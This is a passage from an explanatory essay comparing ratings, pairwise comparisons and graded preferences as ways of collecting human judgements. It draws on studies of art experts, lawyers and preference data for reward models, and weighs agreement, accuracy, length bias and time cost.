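The experts used the rating scale very differently, despite the reference paintings. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of ratings that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. In comparisons, some never called a tie and one called a tie in about a quarter of the answers. Every expert chose the painting labelled A more than half the time, and one chose it 70% of the time. If the software placed the paintings at random, that suggests a bias towards one side of the screen.

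Comparisons produced better agreement than ratings, but they took much more time. A comparison took about as long as a rating, with medians of 21 to 28 seconds for a pair and 12 to 46 seconds for a painting, but each expert made 612 comparisons and only 50 ratings. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still produce better agreement when both formats have the same number of judgements. However, they matched the numbers by deriving 612 comparisons from each expert's 50 ratings, which does not equalise the time.

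A standard formula gives a rough idea of what the same time could have bought. If two experts' rankings have an average correlation of $r$, the combined rankings of two groups of $n$ experts should have a correlation of about

$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

For comparisons, $r$ was 0.739, so five experts together reach 0.93. For ratings, $r$ was 0.621, so nine experts together reach 0.94. Nine experts would need about four hours to rate a category, while five needed about 36 hours to compare the pairs. If the aim is agreement, adding raters looks much faster than adding comparisons. But finding more specialists may be harder than getting more hours from the same ones, and fewer than 612 pairs might have been enough. High agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since experts can share a mistake.

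Zhao and colleagues then combined the formats, taking the order from the comparisons and the scale from the ratings. For each category and aspect, they chose as anchors three to six paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. They scored all the paintings with Elo, the system used to rate chess players, which raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's after each comparison. After every pass through the comparisons, they moved the anchors' scores partway back towards the levels the experts had given them. Finally, they used a formula to convert the scores to the scale from 1 to 5.

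To check the result, they repeated the process with a Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. The two sets of scores differed by 0.157 points on average with anchors and 0.282 points without. This comparison is a weak test of what the ratings contributed, because the same anchors pull both sets of scores towards the same numbers. The rankings from the two methods were almost identical with anchors and very similar without them. The ratings therefore gave the scores a readable scale but had little effect on the order.

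On those terms, the ratings were worth collecting, because they added about 6% to the time spent on comparisons. Adding the comparisons to the ratings would have multiplied the time by 16.

### Lawyers who used both formats

Another 2026 study, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found that comparisons were faster than scores and better at recovering the intended order of quality. The study recruited 51 lawyers to judge answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a summary of a statute. The researchers knew the intended order because they had instructed a language model to write excellent, good or intermediate answers. The software switched each lawyer between the two formats from one task to the next, so no lawyer used both on the same task. The data therefore cannot show whether a lawyer's scores and comparisons contradict each other, and Yang and colleagues leave combining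 the formats to future work.

The lawyers scored each answer with a checklist that awards points for some features and deducts them for others. They took a median of 4.73 minutes to score an answer and 1.92 minutes to compare two. The comparisons favoured the better answer 66.9% of the time, while the scores did so 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. After the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgements for each task, the average correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for scores.

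The comparisons save time only when the list is short. Three answers make three pairs, so the lawyers gave as many comparisons as scores. If a lawyer compared every pair at the same speed, comparing and scoring would take equally long with about six answers. With ten answers, the comparisons would take 86 minutes and the scores 47. A lawyer who ranked the ten answers directly might be faster, but the study did not ask for rankings.

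Part of the comparisons' accuracy may be a preference for long answers. The better answer was the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs. Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again after replacing the weaker answer with a new version longer than the excellent one. The excellent answer had won 70.3% of these comparisons before and won 43.7% afterwards. If reversing the lengths reversed only the effect of length, then

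$$0.703=0.5+Q+L,\qquad 0.437=0.5+Q-L,$$

where $L$ is the part of the advantage associated with length and $Q$ is the rest. This gives $L=0.133$ and $Q=0.070$, so about two-thirds of the advantage over guessing went with length. Length may also reflect quality in legal work, because a thorough answer covers more points, and the longer replacements may have been better in other ways.

Without the effect of length, the excellent answer would win about 57% of comparisons, close to the 54.2% for scores. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 300 pairs all included an excellent answer and nobody repeated the scoring with the lengths reversed. It is therefore uncertain whether comparisons are more accurate than scores. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that even the time saving could come partly from lawyers using length as a shortcut.

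### Asking how much better an answer is

Companies that build language models collect large numbers of judgements of answers, so the price of a second format matters a lot to them. They mostly ask people which of two answers is better and use the results in training. HelpSteer2-Preference, a data set that Nvidia researchers released in 2024, added such preferences to answers that people had already rated. The researchers used each kind of data to train reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer. Neither kind was clearly better, and their best model used both. But that model also had more information about each answer, and, as in the dot experiments, there was no control for this.

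In the next release in the series, HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), judges said which answer was better and by how much, without giving separate ratings. A graded preference records both the order and the size of the gap in a single judgement.

In Whitfill and Slocum's *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), five people went through more than 25,000 pairs of answers and said how much they would hypothetically pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Whitfill and Slocum estimated informally, without timing it, that naming an amount made each pair take roughly 6% to 10% longer.

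Whitfill and Slocum argue that comparisons alone cannot always identify the better of two models. Suppose one model answers a medical question better and the other writes a better letter. Two developers could agree about which answer is better in each case but disagree about which case matters more. Their comparisons would be identical, so any method that used only comparisons would choose the same model for both, which would be wrong for one of them. Judge 2's six-point lead raises the same problem. An organiser who adds up advantages across several questions needs to know how large they are.

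Amounts have the same calibration problem as scores. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which also removes any real difference in how strongly people feel.

Their most direct test used human data on invented pairs of models that gave different answers to only three questions, so that a person could judge the models as a whole. A method that used the amounts picked the model the person preferred in 90.3% of 401 choices, compared with 83.3% for a method that used only the comparisons. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, and the method that used the amounts was right in 44 of them. More comparisons would probably not have helped the second method catch up, because people had already compared the answers to all three questions. However, the same people supplied the amounts and the final choice, so an amount that reflected one person's quirks would still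 have predicted that person's choice.

The gain was larger in a simulation where an existing reward model replaced the human judges and gave the exact size of the gap between each pair of answers. The language model trained on these gaps earned a 50% higher average reward than the one trained only on which answer was better. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that gap sizes would be worth collecting even if they could get only a tenth as many. That may not hold for people, whose estimates of the gaps contain errors that the simulated ones did not.

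With the real amounts, the gain was smaller and less consistent. The table compares two models that Whitfill and Slocum trained on the human data. The first five rows give the share of held-out pairs in which the model favoured the answer people preferred.

| | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by the amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
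| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by another AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on a separate test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The amounts made the model give more weight to substance and less to style, but did not make it better overall at predicting which answer people preferred. The second row favours the amounts because it weights the pairs by the same kind of data that the second model learned from. In the extra 6% to 10% of time, the organisers could have collected about 1,500 to 2,500 more comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum did not test that alternative, but adding so few to 25,000 pairs would probably not produce the same shift, because more comparisons would still not show which differences matter most.
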